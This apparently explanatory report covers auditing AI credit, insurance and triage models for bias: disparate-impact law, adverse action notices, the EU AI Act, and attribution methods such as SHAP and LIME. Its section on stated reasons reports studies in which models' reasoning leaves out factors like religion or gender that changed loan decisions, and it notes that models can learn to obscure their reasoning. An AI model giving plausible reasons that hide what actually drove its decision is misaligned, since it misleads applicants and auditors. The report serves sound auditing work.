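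Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from lenders, also require those lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Agarwal and colleagues report that Freddie Mac issued its mandatory AI governance requirements in December 2025 and Fannie Mae in April 2026. These requirements should help an auditor find out which model made a decision, but documenting a model is different from testing it for bias.

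### The case for and against disparate impact

The legal dispute is about whether the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race covers unintended effects. The CFPB says it does not. Other discrimination laws contain phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in employment law and "otherwise make unavailable" in housing law, but the Act has no equivalent. The old rule relied on congressional reports from 1976, which are not law and came two years after the original ban.

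Opponents reply that one of those reports expressly allowed courts to "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". They also note that the Act makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. In 2015, they add, the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under a second section of the housing law that has no phrase about consequences. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained that part of its ruling and relied on an earlier case in which a neighbouring phrase referred to effects. Their point about the housing law seems to be the opponents' best textual argument, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the agency.

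The policy arguments matter more for language models. Supporters of disparate impact argue that intentional discrimination is hard to prove and that automated models make it harder. For example, the health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied disadvantaged Black patients, although race was not an input and nobody had to intend the result. A law that covers only intentional discrimination might not apply to a lending model with the same fault.

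Critics worry that lenders will start considering race to avoid liability for unequal results, which would itself be discrimination. Coots and colleagues found a real case of this conflict at an online lender, where adding sex and race to the model would have corrected its prices but broken the law. Opponents of the new rule object that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders considering race to avoid liability. They also argue that the number of loans isn't fixed, unlike the number of college places, so approving one applicant needn't mean refusing another.

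The two sides also disagree about innovation. In *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, America's Credit Unions argues that the change reduces uncertainty and avoids discouraging "innovative, inclusive credit programs". But lenders that offer mortgages or operate in states with their own disparate impact laws still have to run the tests, so they may save less than the rule's supporters hope. Some industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race for these tests.

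### The four-fifths rule

Auditors often borrow the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines issued in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate (an adverse impact ratio below 0.8).

The rule is too lenient on lenders that approve most applicants. GPT-4 Turbo approved 96% of the applications labelled white and 87% of those labelled Black, a ratio of 0.91, so it would have passed. But it denied the versions labelled Black at more than three times the rate of those labelled white, 13% against 4%. Of the eight models that Bowen and colleagues tested, only the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would have failed, with a ratio of 0.57.

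The rule can also flag differences that are due to chance. If a lender approves eight of ten white applicants and six of ten Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, but with so few applicants the gap could easily be due to chance. The threshold is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, so an auditor should also report the gap and its margin of error.

### Rules for insurers and hospitals

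States do most of the insurance regulation in the United States. In 2021, Colorado passed the most detailed testing law, which bans insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The law defines unfair discrimination as a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group, intended or not, that goes beyond what the insurance risk justifies. Colorado's governance rules have covered life insurers since November 2023, and health and private car insurers since October 2025. A 2023 draft testing rule proposed that life insurers estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then investigate any statistically significant gap in approval rates of at least five percentage points.

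Colorado's broader AI law, passed in 2024, covered lending, insurance and healthcare. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including disparate impact. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, while they argued over how to narrow it. The law may have been amended since then.

Other states require less. Texas, for example, focuses only on intentional discrimination, according to Alston & Bird. Insurify's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules for state regulators, has been piloting a tool for examining insurers' AI. The tool consists essentially of questionnaires about where an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems are high-risk and what data they rely on. A regulator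 could use the answers to decide which model to test, but would still need to run the test. The NAIC also fears that a White House order on national AI policy could stop states from regulating AI in pricing, underwriting and claims.

The main US rule for triage comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applied the ban to tools that support clinical decisions. From May 2025, it required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Nearly every triage note states the patient's age and sex, so a language model that reads these notes would almost certainly be one of these tools. But "reasonable efforts" is vague, and a hospital could meet the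 standard without measuring a flip rate.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes three relevant uses as high-risk: assessing people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. It doesn't list car insurance, so the vehicle claims model that Huang and colleagues simulated would probably fall outside these categories.

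The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act sets no maximum flip rate or approval gap, so an auditor would have to justify the choice of measure.

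### What investigators and researchers can see

| Who | What they can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts attorney general | Policies, internal messages, raw data under the settlement | Settlement gives no size for the racial gap |
| Patients suing UnitedHealth | Design and oversight documents, developers' names | No source code, rules or underlying data |
| Homeowners suing State Farm | Information identifying the screening tools | Class-wide claims data left for later |
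| EU authorities | Documentation, training and test data | Source code only as a last resort |
| Outside researchers | Model answers, public records | No company logs or internal messages |

Under the EU Act, authorities can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found other tests and documents insufficient. The UnitedHealth order also favoured documents over code, though for a different reason. Legal power does not automatically bring access to a language model's internals in either system. A lender that rents its model from a supplier may not have the weights to hand over, and source code alone would reveal little about what the model learned in training.

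Researchers have less access but more control over the test. Bowen and colleagues could submit 6,000 versions of mortgage applications and measure the effect of race directly, while the homeowners suing State Farm spent years trying to establish which software to examine. An investigator with legal powers could obtain the company's real prompts and cases and run a paired-case experiment on them. This would have to happen early in the investigation, because suppliers sometimes retire a model with little or no notice, and the company's documents can't show how a retired model would have treated the same applicant under another name.

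## Whether a model's stated reasons reveal its criteria

A language model will generate reasons for any decision when prompted, and they usually sound sensible. In the main experiment on this question, however, all seven models' reasons omitted factors that had shifted their decisions. An auditor therefore learns much more from a reason that mentions race or religion than from one that doesn't. The omissions also matter for lenders, who must by law explain their refusals and may be tempted to pass on a model's reasons.

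### Duties to explain a decision

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons, usually in a letter called an adverse action notice. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this duty, requires the reasons to describe accurately "the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't omit a principal reason, even one that may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

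The commentary covers scorecards and human underwriters. If the lender used a scorecard to refuse the applicant, it can calculate the reasons, for example by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. If an underwriter made the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the file. Neither approach suits a language model well, because it has no points to compare and its own account of what it considered may be wrong.

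The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) barred lenders from using a model so opaque that they couldn't give accurate reasons for its refusals. The CFPB also warned that explanation methods applied after the decision only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy. A second circular, summarised in Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023), added that lenders can't use a reason from a standard form if it is too broad or isn't the real one.

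The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The duty remains because the circulars only interpreted existing rules. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists the three main changes that took effect in July 2026, and none concerns these notices.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. But a list of that data doesn't show which facts led to the refusal, since a model can receive a fact as input without giving it any weight.

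In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, under this right, the assessment company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

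Two newer EU laws go further. The Consumer Credit Directive, whose text Lawplayer reproduces, gives borrowers the right to a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of their personal data. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the article applies even when a person makes the final decision.

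It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. Its original start date has passed, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU has adopted amendments, called the AI Omnibus, that postpone the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of Chapter III, which would not include Article 86, in Chapter IX. However, the delayed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system is subject to Article 86 yet.

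### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

A stated reason is plausible if someone who reads the file would accept it, and faithful if it describes what influenced the decision. Both the US commentary and the EU court require faithful reasons, but someone reading a model's explanation can judge only whether it is plausible.

Suppose a model refuses an applicant whose debts are high relative to income and gives the debts as its reason. An auditor can check this by lowering the debts and seeing whether the model now approves the loan. The auditor also has to change things the model didn't mention, such as the applicant's religion, and see whether the decision stays the same. A reason can pass the first check and fail the second, because debts and religion may both have affected the decision.

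An auditor can occasionally disprove a stated reason using only the file. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, the finance model cited a credit history that the prompt didn't contain. But most stated reasons refer to something in the file.

It also matters when the model writes its reasons. Reasons written after a decision, like the denial codes in that experiment, can't have influenced it, but a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, can, because the model uses that text to produce the answer. The model also has the whole application as input, so the applicant's religion could affect the answer directly, or it could affect how the model describes the debts. In the second case, the refusal would follow logically from that description, so the reasoning would look sound.

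### Searching for unstated factors

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unstated factors, which are input features that affect a model's decisions but don't appear in its reasoning. Their method needs only the model's answers and reasoning text.

1. Propose factors. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests what might affect a decision, such as gender or tone of writing. It doesn't see any answers from the model under test.
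2. Create paired inputs. For each factor, a language model writes one version of an application that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it. Another model discards factors whose two versions also differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
3. Test for flips. The model under test decides both versions, and McNemar's test shows whether the changed decisions favour one of them. To limit false alarms, the researchers divide the 5% significance level by the number of factors under test. They start with 20 applications per group and double the number at each stage, dropping factors that have little chance of reaching significance.
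4. Check the reasoning. For each pair in which the decision changed, a language model checks whether the reasoning cited the factor as a justification. Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing the fact as irrelevant does.

To save money, the researchers also drop any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications.

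The formal definition combines the last two steps. Let $D^+$ be the set of applications that the model approves only when the factor is strengthened, and $D^-$ the set it approves only when the factor is weakened. Let $V(x)=1$ if the reasoning for either version of application $x$ cites the factor, and 0 otherwise. The factor is unstated if $D^+$ and $D^-$ differ significantly in size and

$$\frac{1}{|D^+\cup D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^+\cup D^-}V(x)\le 0.3.$$

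In other words, the model cites the factor in at most 30% of the pairs in which its decision changed. The 30% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but Arcuschin and colleagues found that most factors had either a high or a low citation rate, so a slightly different one would have changed few results.

### Loan decisions by seven models

The loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications. The table covers only unstated factors and shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model approved the version with the favoured characteristic. Where a cell has two figures, they come from different ways of signalling the same characteristic.

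| Model | Women | Racial or ethnic minority | Minority religion | Fluent English | Formal tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1 | – | – | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | – | – | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7, 2.8 | – | – | 2.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5, 1.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.1 | – | – | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 2.2 | 2.0, 2.2 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 3.7, 6.0 | 3.7 | – | – |

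A factor marked with a dash may still have had an effect. The model may have cited it too often for it to count as unstated, or the software may not have proposed it for that model.

Every unstated effect of gender favoured women, and every unstated effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. The researchers found the same in hiring and university admissions. Claude 3 Opus, by contrast, had favoured white applicants in the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues. The direction of bias may have reversed between these generations of Claude, but the two studies used different applications, and this method would not report a penalty that a model openly cited.

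Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 points in their hiring test and describe these sizes as lower bounds, because their strict statistics miss weaker effects. That is a good reason to think there are more unstated factors than they found, but not that the measured effects are too small. Strict tests and early stopping tend to select factors that happened to look strong in the sample, which can make their effects look larger than they are.

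### One application with two explanations

In the clearest example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The refusal treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither response cited religion. A lender could have put "debt-to-income ratio" on the refusal notice, and the applicant would have had no reason to doubt it.

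This pair alone doesn't prove that religion changed the decision, because Claude answered each version only once and might have changed its answer anyway. The evidence is that, across all 2,500 pairs, Claude approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, and chance would produce a difference that large only about once in a million tests. These figures imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it.

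The 130 changes in the opposite direction raise a problem for the 30% threshold. If they are mostly noise, then noise probably explains about 130 of the 220 changes as well, which leaves about 90 that religion caused. A model that cited religion in exactly those 90 pairs would have a citation rate of 26%, and the method would still label religion an unstated factor. Claude's rate was 12.4%, so it probably failed to cite religion in some decisions that religion had changed. But an auditor can't tell which citation rates are suspiciously low without knowing how many of the changes are noise.

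### What the search finds and misses

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by planting biases for and against each of 20 factors in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. In half of the 80 tests, they told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and in the other half to state it openly. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%), always with the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the checking model wrongly counted related terms in ordinary financial reasoning as mentions of the factor.

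This is good evidence that the method can catch a strong hidden bias. But an explicit instruction probably has more influence than a preference picked up in training, so the method may find fewer than 85% of the biases that models acquire on their own. When the researchers repeated the loan test on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, they found gender bias every time and a preference for fluent English four times.

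The final step relies on a language model to judge what counts as citing a factor. On 100 samples, this checker agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the checker was more often the one that found a citation, so it probably undercounted unstated factors. But it can also miss indirect mentions, such as when the audited model praises an applicant's work for a particular community organisation, which may be a reference to ethnicity.

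The method also can't find a factor that nobody proposes. The 30 applications used to generate ideas might not include a college or a turn of phrase that affects the model's decisions. Auditors can add their own ideas, and for lending they probably should, since they may know of local proxies that a language model wouldn't suggest.

Arcuschin and colleagues emphasise that an unstated factor is not necessarily unfair. A formal tone has little obvious connection with repaying a loan, but it isn't a protected attribute. Fluent English is more worrying because it can be a proxy for national origin, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts treating applicants differently on that basis. An auditor would need repayment records to find out whether either preference is justified. A model's stated reasons may also include a factor that it shouldn't use.

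### Bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer

Auditors could look for bias by reading a model's reasoning if biased answers always came with biased reasoning. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using the 58,492 questions about social groups in the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). A typical question describes two people of different races at the scene of a crime and asks who did it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that names one of them may be relying on a stereotype.

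Rajwal and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to classify each piece of reasoning as biased or not. They then calculated the correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers for 11 kinds of bias. It was below 0.6 for all of them, and ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 for age, nationality and social class. They conclude that models that give biased answers don't always produce biased reasoning.

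That conclusion is probably right, but the correlations make the link look weaker than it is. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes. The correlation between two yes-or-no measures also has a ceiling when one is more common than the other. If 10% of the reasoning is biased and 30% of the answers are wrong, the highest possible correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.7}{0.9\times0.3}}\approx0.51,$$

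even if every piece of biased reasoning leads to a wrong answer. A correlation of 0.5 could therefore mean that biased reasoning is a reliable warning sign, but that many biased answers come without one.

In another experiment, the researchers found that the reasoning does affect the answer. Inserting unbiased reasoning into the prompt generally improved the models' answers, and inserting biased reasoning made them worse. Unbiased reasoning helped less when it came from a different model. Asking for reasoning made some models fairer and others less fair, much as step-by-step prompts had mixed effects in triage.

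Rajwal and colleagues also developed a test of whether a model's reasoning supports its answer. They give the model the question and its earlier reasoning without the facts of the case, then compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers with those it assigned when it saw the facts. If the probabilities differ greatly, something other than the reasoning probably determined the original answer. An auditor could apply this test to loan decisions, but it would miss cases like the application with the religious affiliation, where the reasoning about debts fully supported the refusal but religion may have affected which argument the model wrote.

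### Models trained to reason

Many recent models, known as reasoning models, have had extra training in which they work through problems at length and are rewarded for correct final answers. They write much more before they answer, but the extra text may not show more of what influences them, because a model can reach the rewarded answer without listing everything that affected it.

Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without reasoning training. On loan applications, the method excluded 97.0% of proposed factors for QwQ and 97.2% for the other model because the models cited them too often. Both models had the same number of unstated factors, though not all the same ones. The researchers suggest that reasoning training changes which biases appear without making the reasoning more faithful. So few factors were left to test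 in each model that the comparison could easily have missed a moderate improvement in faithfulness.

Grok 4.1 Fast gave the most open reasoning of the seven models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It also speculated about race from names, writing that an applicant called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. But this openness only partly explains why Grok had few unstated factors. Of the 30 unstated factors found in the other six models, 27 did not qualify for Grok, 10 because it mentioned them too often and 17 because they had no significant effect on its decisions.

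All seven models date from 2025, so these results may not hold for models lenders can buy at the end of 2026. Repeating the loan test on newer models would show whether their stated reasons reveal more of their criteria.

### When a stated reason helps

When a model openly cites a forbidden factor, the auditor gets a lead that would otherwise take thousands of paired cases to find. In university admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour because it "adds diversity value". If a lender's model wrote something similar about a loan, an auditor could find it by searching the logs. The auditor should then rerun the application several times without that factor, because a model can cite a factor that didn't change the decision.

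On loan applications, Grok often noted a demographic detail and called it irrelevant to underwriting. Such a disclaimer may be accurate, or the detail may have affected the decision anyway. Because the method counts a disclaimer as a citation, it would exclude the factor even if it had changed many decisions. Auditors should therefore test disclaimed factors separately.

Reasons also help the person who receives them. According to the CFPB's 2022 circular, adverse action notices let applicants correct mistakes, and they discourage discrimination because lenders know they will have to explain themselves. Even incomplete reasons can help applicants correct mistakes. An applicant who learns that the model misread her income, for example, can send in a new pay slip. But notices are less effective at discouraging discrimination when the lender uses a language model, because the model's stated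 reasons may not reveal a criterion, and a lender can't be deterred from using one it doesn't know about.

Pressure to produce acceptable reasons could make a model's stated reasons an even less reliable guide to its criteria. If lenders complain whenever a model mentions race, its supplier may train it to stop doing so, and race could then still affect its decisions without appearing in its reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn to obscure their reasoning. If a new version of a model no longer mentions race, an auditor should rerun the paired cases before concluding that race no longer affects its decisions.

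## Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations

An auditor who doesn't trust a model's own account of its decision can change the input many times and work out which parts affected the answer. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed it, such as "approved if income were $5,000 higher". Both methods can show that a model uses information it shouldn't, but they can't show that it is fair, mainly because a model can disadvantage a racial group without using race as an input.

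### Dividing a score between two inputs

Suppose a model gives loan applications an approval score between 0 and 1, and an auditor wants to know how much income and postcode each contributed to one applicant's score. The auditor runs the model four times.

| Information given | Approval score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 |
| Income only | 0.55 |
| Postcode only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one input at a time from the full application. Removing income lowers the score by 0.10, and removing the postcode lowers it by 0.05. But together the two inputs raise the score by 0.20, so the method leaves a quarter of the increase unexplained. This happens because the inputs overlap. Income adds 0.15 on its own, but only 0.10 when the postcode is already included.

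In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share the proceeds of a game among players whose contributions overlap in this way. His solution averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. Income adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.125. The postcode adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its value is 0.075. The values add up to the full 0.20.

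With $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of the other inputs, and $v(S)$ is the score when the model has only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

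*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) sets out the properties that make Shapley values attractive. The values add up to the difference between the score with all inputs and the score with none, two inputs with identical effects get equal values, and an input that never changes the score gets zero. But calculating them exactly requires scoring every combination of inputs, which means more than a million runs for 20 inputs. SHAP, the most widely used software for this, therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

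LIME, another popular method, also runs the model on altered versions of a case. It then finds the weighted sum of inputs that best matches the model's scores, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. If all four versions in the example counted equally, LIME would also give 0.125 and 0.075. If the version with neither input counted for almost nothing, LIME would give about 0.10 and 0.05. Both answers are defensible, so two methods can give different results for the same model even when both are applied correctly.

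### Gradients and internal access

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and gradient methods measure how quickly the score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Calculating this requires the model's weights, and *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) points out that customers of hosted models can't obtain them.

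A plain gradient is misleading when a model is very confident, because small changes then barely move the score. Integrated gradients, which *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) describes among the methods used on clinical models, deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $x^0$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

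These values also add up to the difference between the model's scores for the real input and the baseline. But most points on the path between the two are mixtures of numbers that don't correspond to any word, so the calculation relies on the model's response to inputs it would never receive.

| Method | Access | Model runs per case |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Outputs | One per input, plus one |
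| LIME | Outputs | Often hundreds |
| SHAP | Outputs | Often hundreds |
| Integrated gradients | Internal | Often dozens |
| Counterfactual search | Outputs | Depends on the search |

Gradient methods use a model's internals but still only score its inputs, so internal access doesn't make them better at finding unfairness. Learning what the model computes between input and output requires other techniques, such as altering its activations.

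### From a form to a text

A conventional credit model has fixed fields, but a language model reads text, so the auditor has to decide whether to measure the influence of words, sentences or whole facts. Deleting words can also change what a file means. If an auditor deletes "no" from "no history of default", the score will probably fall, but that doesn't show that the model treated "no" as a strength. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) warns that deletion can leave broken text on which a model still makes confident predictions, and that the resulting explanations often highlight trivial words.

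Every attribution is relative to a baseline, and no baseline is obviously correct for text. Naudot and colleagues use an empty text, while other researchers replace words with a neutral symbol or with details from typical applicants. The choice can reverse a result. An income of $50,000 may raise the score compared with a file that gives no income, but lower it compared with a file that gives $70,000.

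Random variation between runs can also make the values add up to the wrong total. In the two-input example, both values depend on the score for income alone. If the model returned 0.55 the first time and 0.49 the second, the postcode's value would rise from 0.075 to 0.105, and the total would be 0.23 instead of 0.20. Naudot and colleagues show that storing and reusing each answer makes the values add up again. But this also makes the model look more consistent than it is, so an auditor should repeat the whole calculation to see how much the values change.

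### Repeated evidence in triage notes

Delaunay compared these methods on models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One invented triage note described a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, both signs of a stroke. It also mentioned that he wore reading glasses and had come by ambulance because a relative insisted. The model gave a 98.7% probability that he needed immediate care.

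| Method | Five highest-ranked words |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | minutes, droop, glasses, arrived, insistence |
| LIME | droop, slurred, sudden, speech, ambulance |
| SHAP | slurred, ambulance, sudden, emergency, droop |

Leave-one-out did badly because the signs of stroke are redundant. Removing any single word changed the probability by less than one percentage point, so irrelevant words such as "glasses" ranked near the top. LIME and SHAP, which remove several words at once, found the main signs. Delaunay writes that such methods put the three main stroke words first, but ordinary SHAP ranked "ambulance" second. An auditor should investigate such a result because arrival by ambulance was a possible proxy for race in Zhang's data.

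Nobody knows which words determined the decision in the stroke case. Delaunay therefore also gave the models explicit rules, such as to rate a patient as urgent if the note contained either of two code words. When both words were present, SHAP identified them with 97% to 99% precision across six models, compared with 74% for LIME and 64% for leave-one-out. With three code words, LIME's precision fell to 49%. This is strong evidence for SHAP on short notes with simple rules, but real notes are longer and a model's real criteria are less simple.

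Leave-one-out attribution can miss bias when several words reveal the same trait. For example, a patient's sex may appear in a name, a title and several pronouns. Each of these words could score near zero even if the model rates women as less urgent, because the others still reveal the patient's sex. A paired-case experiment avoids this problem by changing all of them together.

### A low score for race

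A model's predictions can differ greatly between racial groups even when feature attribution gives race almost no importance. In an example from *FairLint-DL* (2026), a small neural network was trained on census data to predict income. The SHAP importance of race was only 0.010, but the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.56. That gap alone doesn't prove the model is unfair, because incomes do differ between groups. Likely proxies for race include postcodes, surnames and occupations, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026).

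If race is correlated with another input, the two can share the credit in more than one reasonable way. Suppose a model uses only the postcode and gives a score of 0.70 in the north of a city and 0.50 in the south. Half of all applicants live in each area, so the average score is 0.60. Half of the applicants are Black and half are white, and 80% of the Black applicants live in the south, compared with 20% of the white ones. A Black applicant from the south therefore scores 0.10 below average. The auditor can divide this shortfall in two ways:

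- Fill in a missing postcode at random from all applicants. The model ignores race, so race gets 0 and the postcode gets −0.10.
- Fill in a missing postcode from applicants of the same race. Knowing only that the applicant is Black lowers the expected score to 0.54. Race therefore contributes −0.06 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after the postcode, for an average of −0.03. The postcode gets the other −0.07.

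The zero correctly shows that the model doesn't use race directly, which is relevant to disparate treatment, while the −0.03 shows that race predicts the score, which is relevant to disparate impact. An auditor who reports either number without saying how the method filled in missing inputs could mislead a court. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP can spread credit between a protected attribute and its proxies in ways that are technically correct but misleading about where the discrimination comes from.

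Loan data contain many overlapping inputs. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small language models with LightGBM, a conventional model built from decision trees, on past loans from the US lender LendingClub. In LightGBM, the lender's detailed sub-grade had an importance of 0.062 and the broader grade 0.013. In the language model Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0.046 and 0.079. But a sub-grade such as B3 contains the grade B, so the two models may rely on much the same information even though they rank these inputs differently.

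Overlap between inputs can also hide a factor from the applicant. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) applied SHAP to a conventional credit model with 17 inputs. A previous default ranked sixteenth in importance, apparently because the loan grade already reflected it. A refusal notice based on that ranking would cite the grade and leave out the default.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that if a proxy and a legitimate input are strongly correlated and about equally useful, a SHAP audit of one trained model will flag the proxy only about half the time. Retraining the model from a different random starting point could reverse the ranking of the two inputs. This is less of a problem for an auditor who cares about one particular model, because the retrained model may actually use the inputs differently. But a clean result for one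 version is still weak evidence about the next. The paper's remedy is to average over many trained models, which is hardly practical for a large language model.

A developer can also make an explanation look innocent without making the decisions fairer, as *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) shows.

### How well the methods agree

Practitioners have long known that attribution methods give conflicting answers. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants had encountered this in their daily work. In 86% of responses to the accompanying survey, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

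Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on credit data. The two methods shared eight of their ten highest-ranked inputs, but put only 20 of the 28 possible pairs of those eight in the same order. Random ordering would give 14 on average. LIME's top input, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Some of the disagreement may come from the samples, because the researchers explained 100 applications with SHAP and only 50 with LIME. Still, a lender that must name the principal reasons for a refusal could name different ones depending on which method it uses.

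They also found that income raised the predicted risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest. They treat this as a sign of instability, but it seems more likely to be mostly normal behaviour. SHAP compares each applicant with a typical one, so a sensible model should count a low income against an applicant and a high income in their favour.

Attribution methods can agree even less on text. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and integrated gradients to rank explanations for 10,880 general-knowledge questions, and the two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that some methods systematically favour particular words or positions in the text, whatever the content, which may be one cause of the disagreement.

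Sampling adds further variation. LIME chooses its altered versions of the input at random, so two runs can highlight different words. Delaunay's models always gave the same answer to the same input, but for one variant of SHAP, the word rankings from 512 and 1,024 altered versions had a correlation of only 0.86.

Using more versions would help but take longer. Explaining one case with 512 versions took 13 to 54 seconds on Delaunay's faster models. An ordinary language model that reasoned before answering took about 18 to 29 seconds per answer, so the same explanation would take about two and a half to four hours if the answers came one at a time. AlMarri and colleagues used a form of SHAP that requires less computation, but it still took about 440 model runs per loan application. An auditor could use that many runs to test 220 pairs of applications.

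### Attributions and a model's own account

An auditor can compare feature attributions with a model's stated reasons. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four small open models whether each input had a positive, negative or neutral effect on predictions of bankruptcy, loan repayment and licence expiry. They used SHAP to estimate the direction of each effect. Average agreement between the models' answers and SHAP ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and on whether the prompt asked for a rationale. Guessing would give about 33%.

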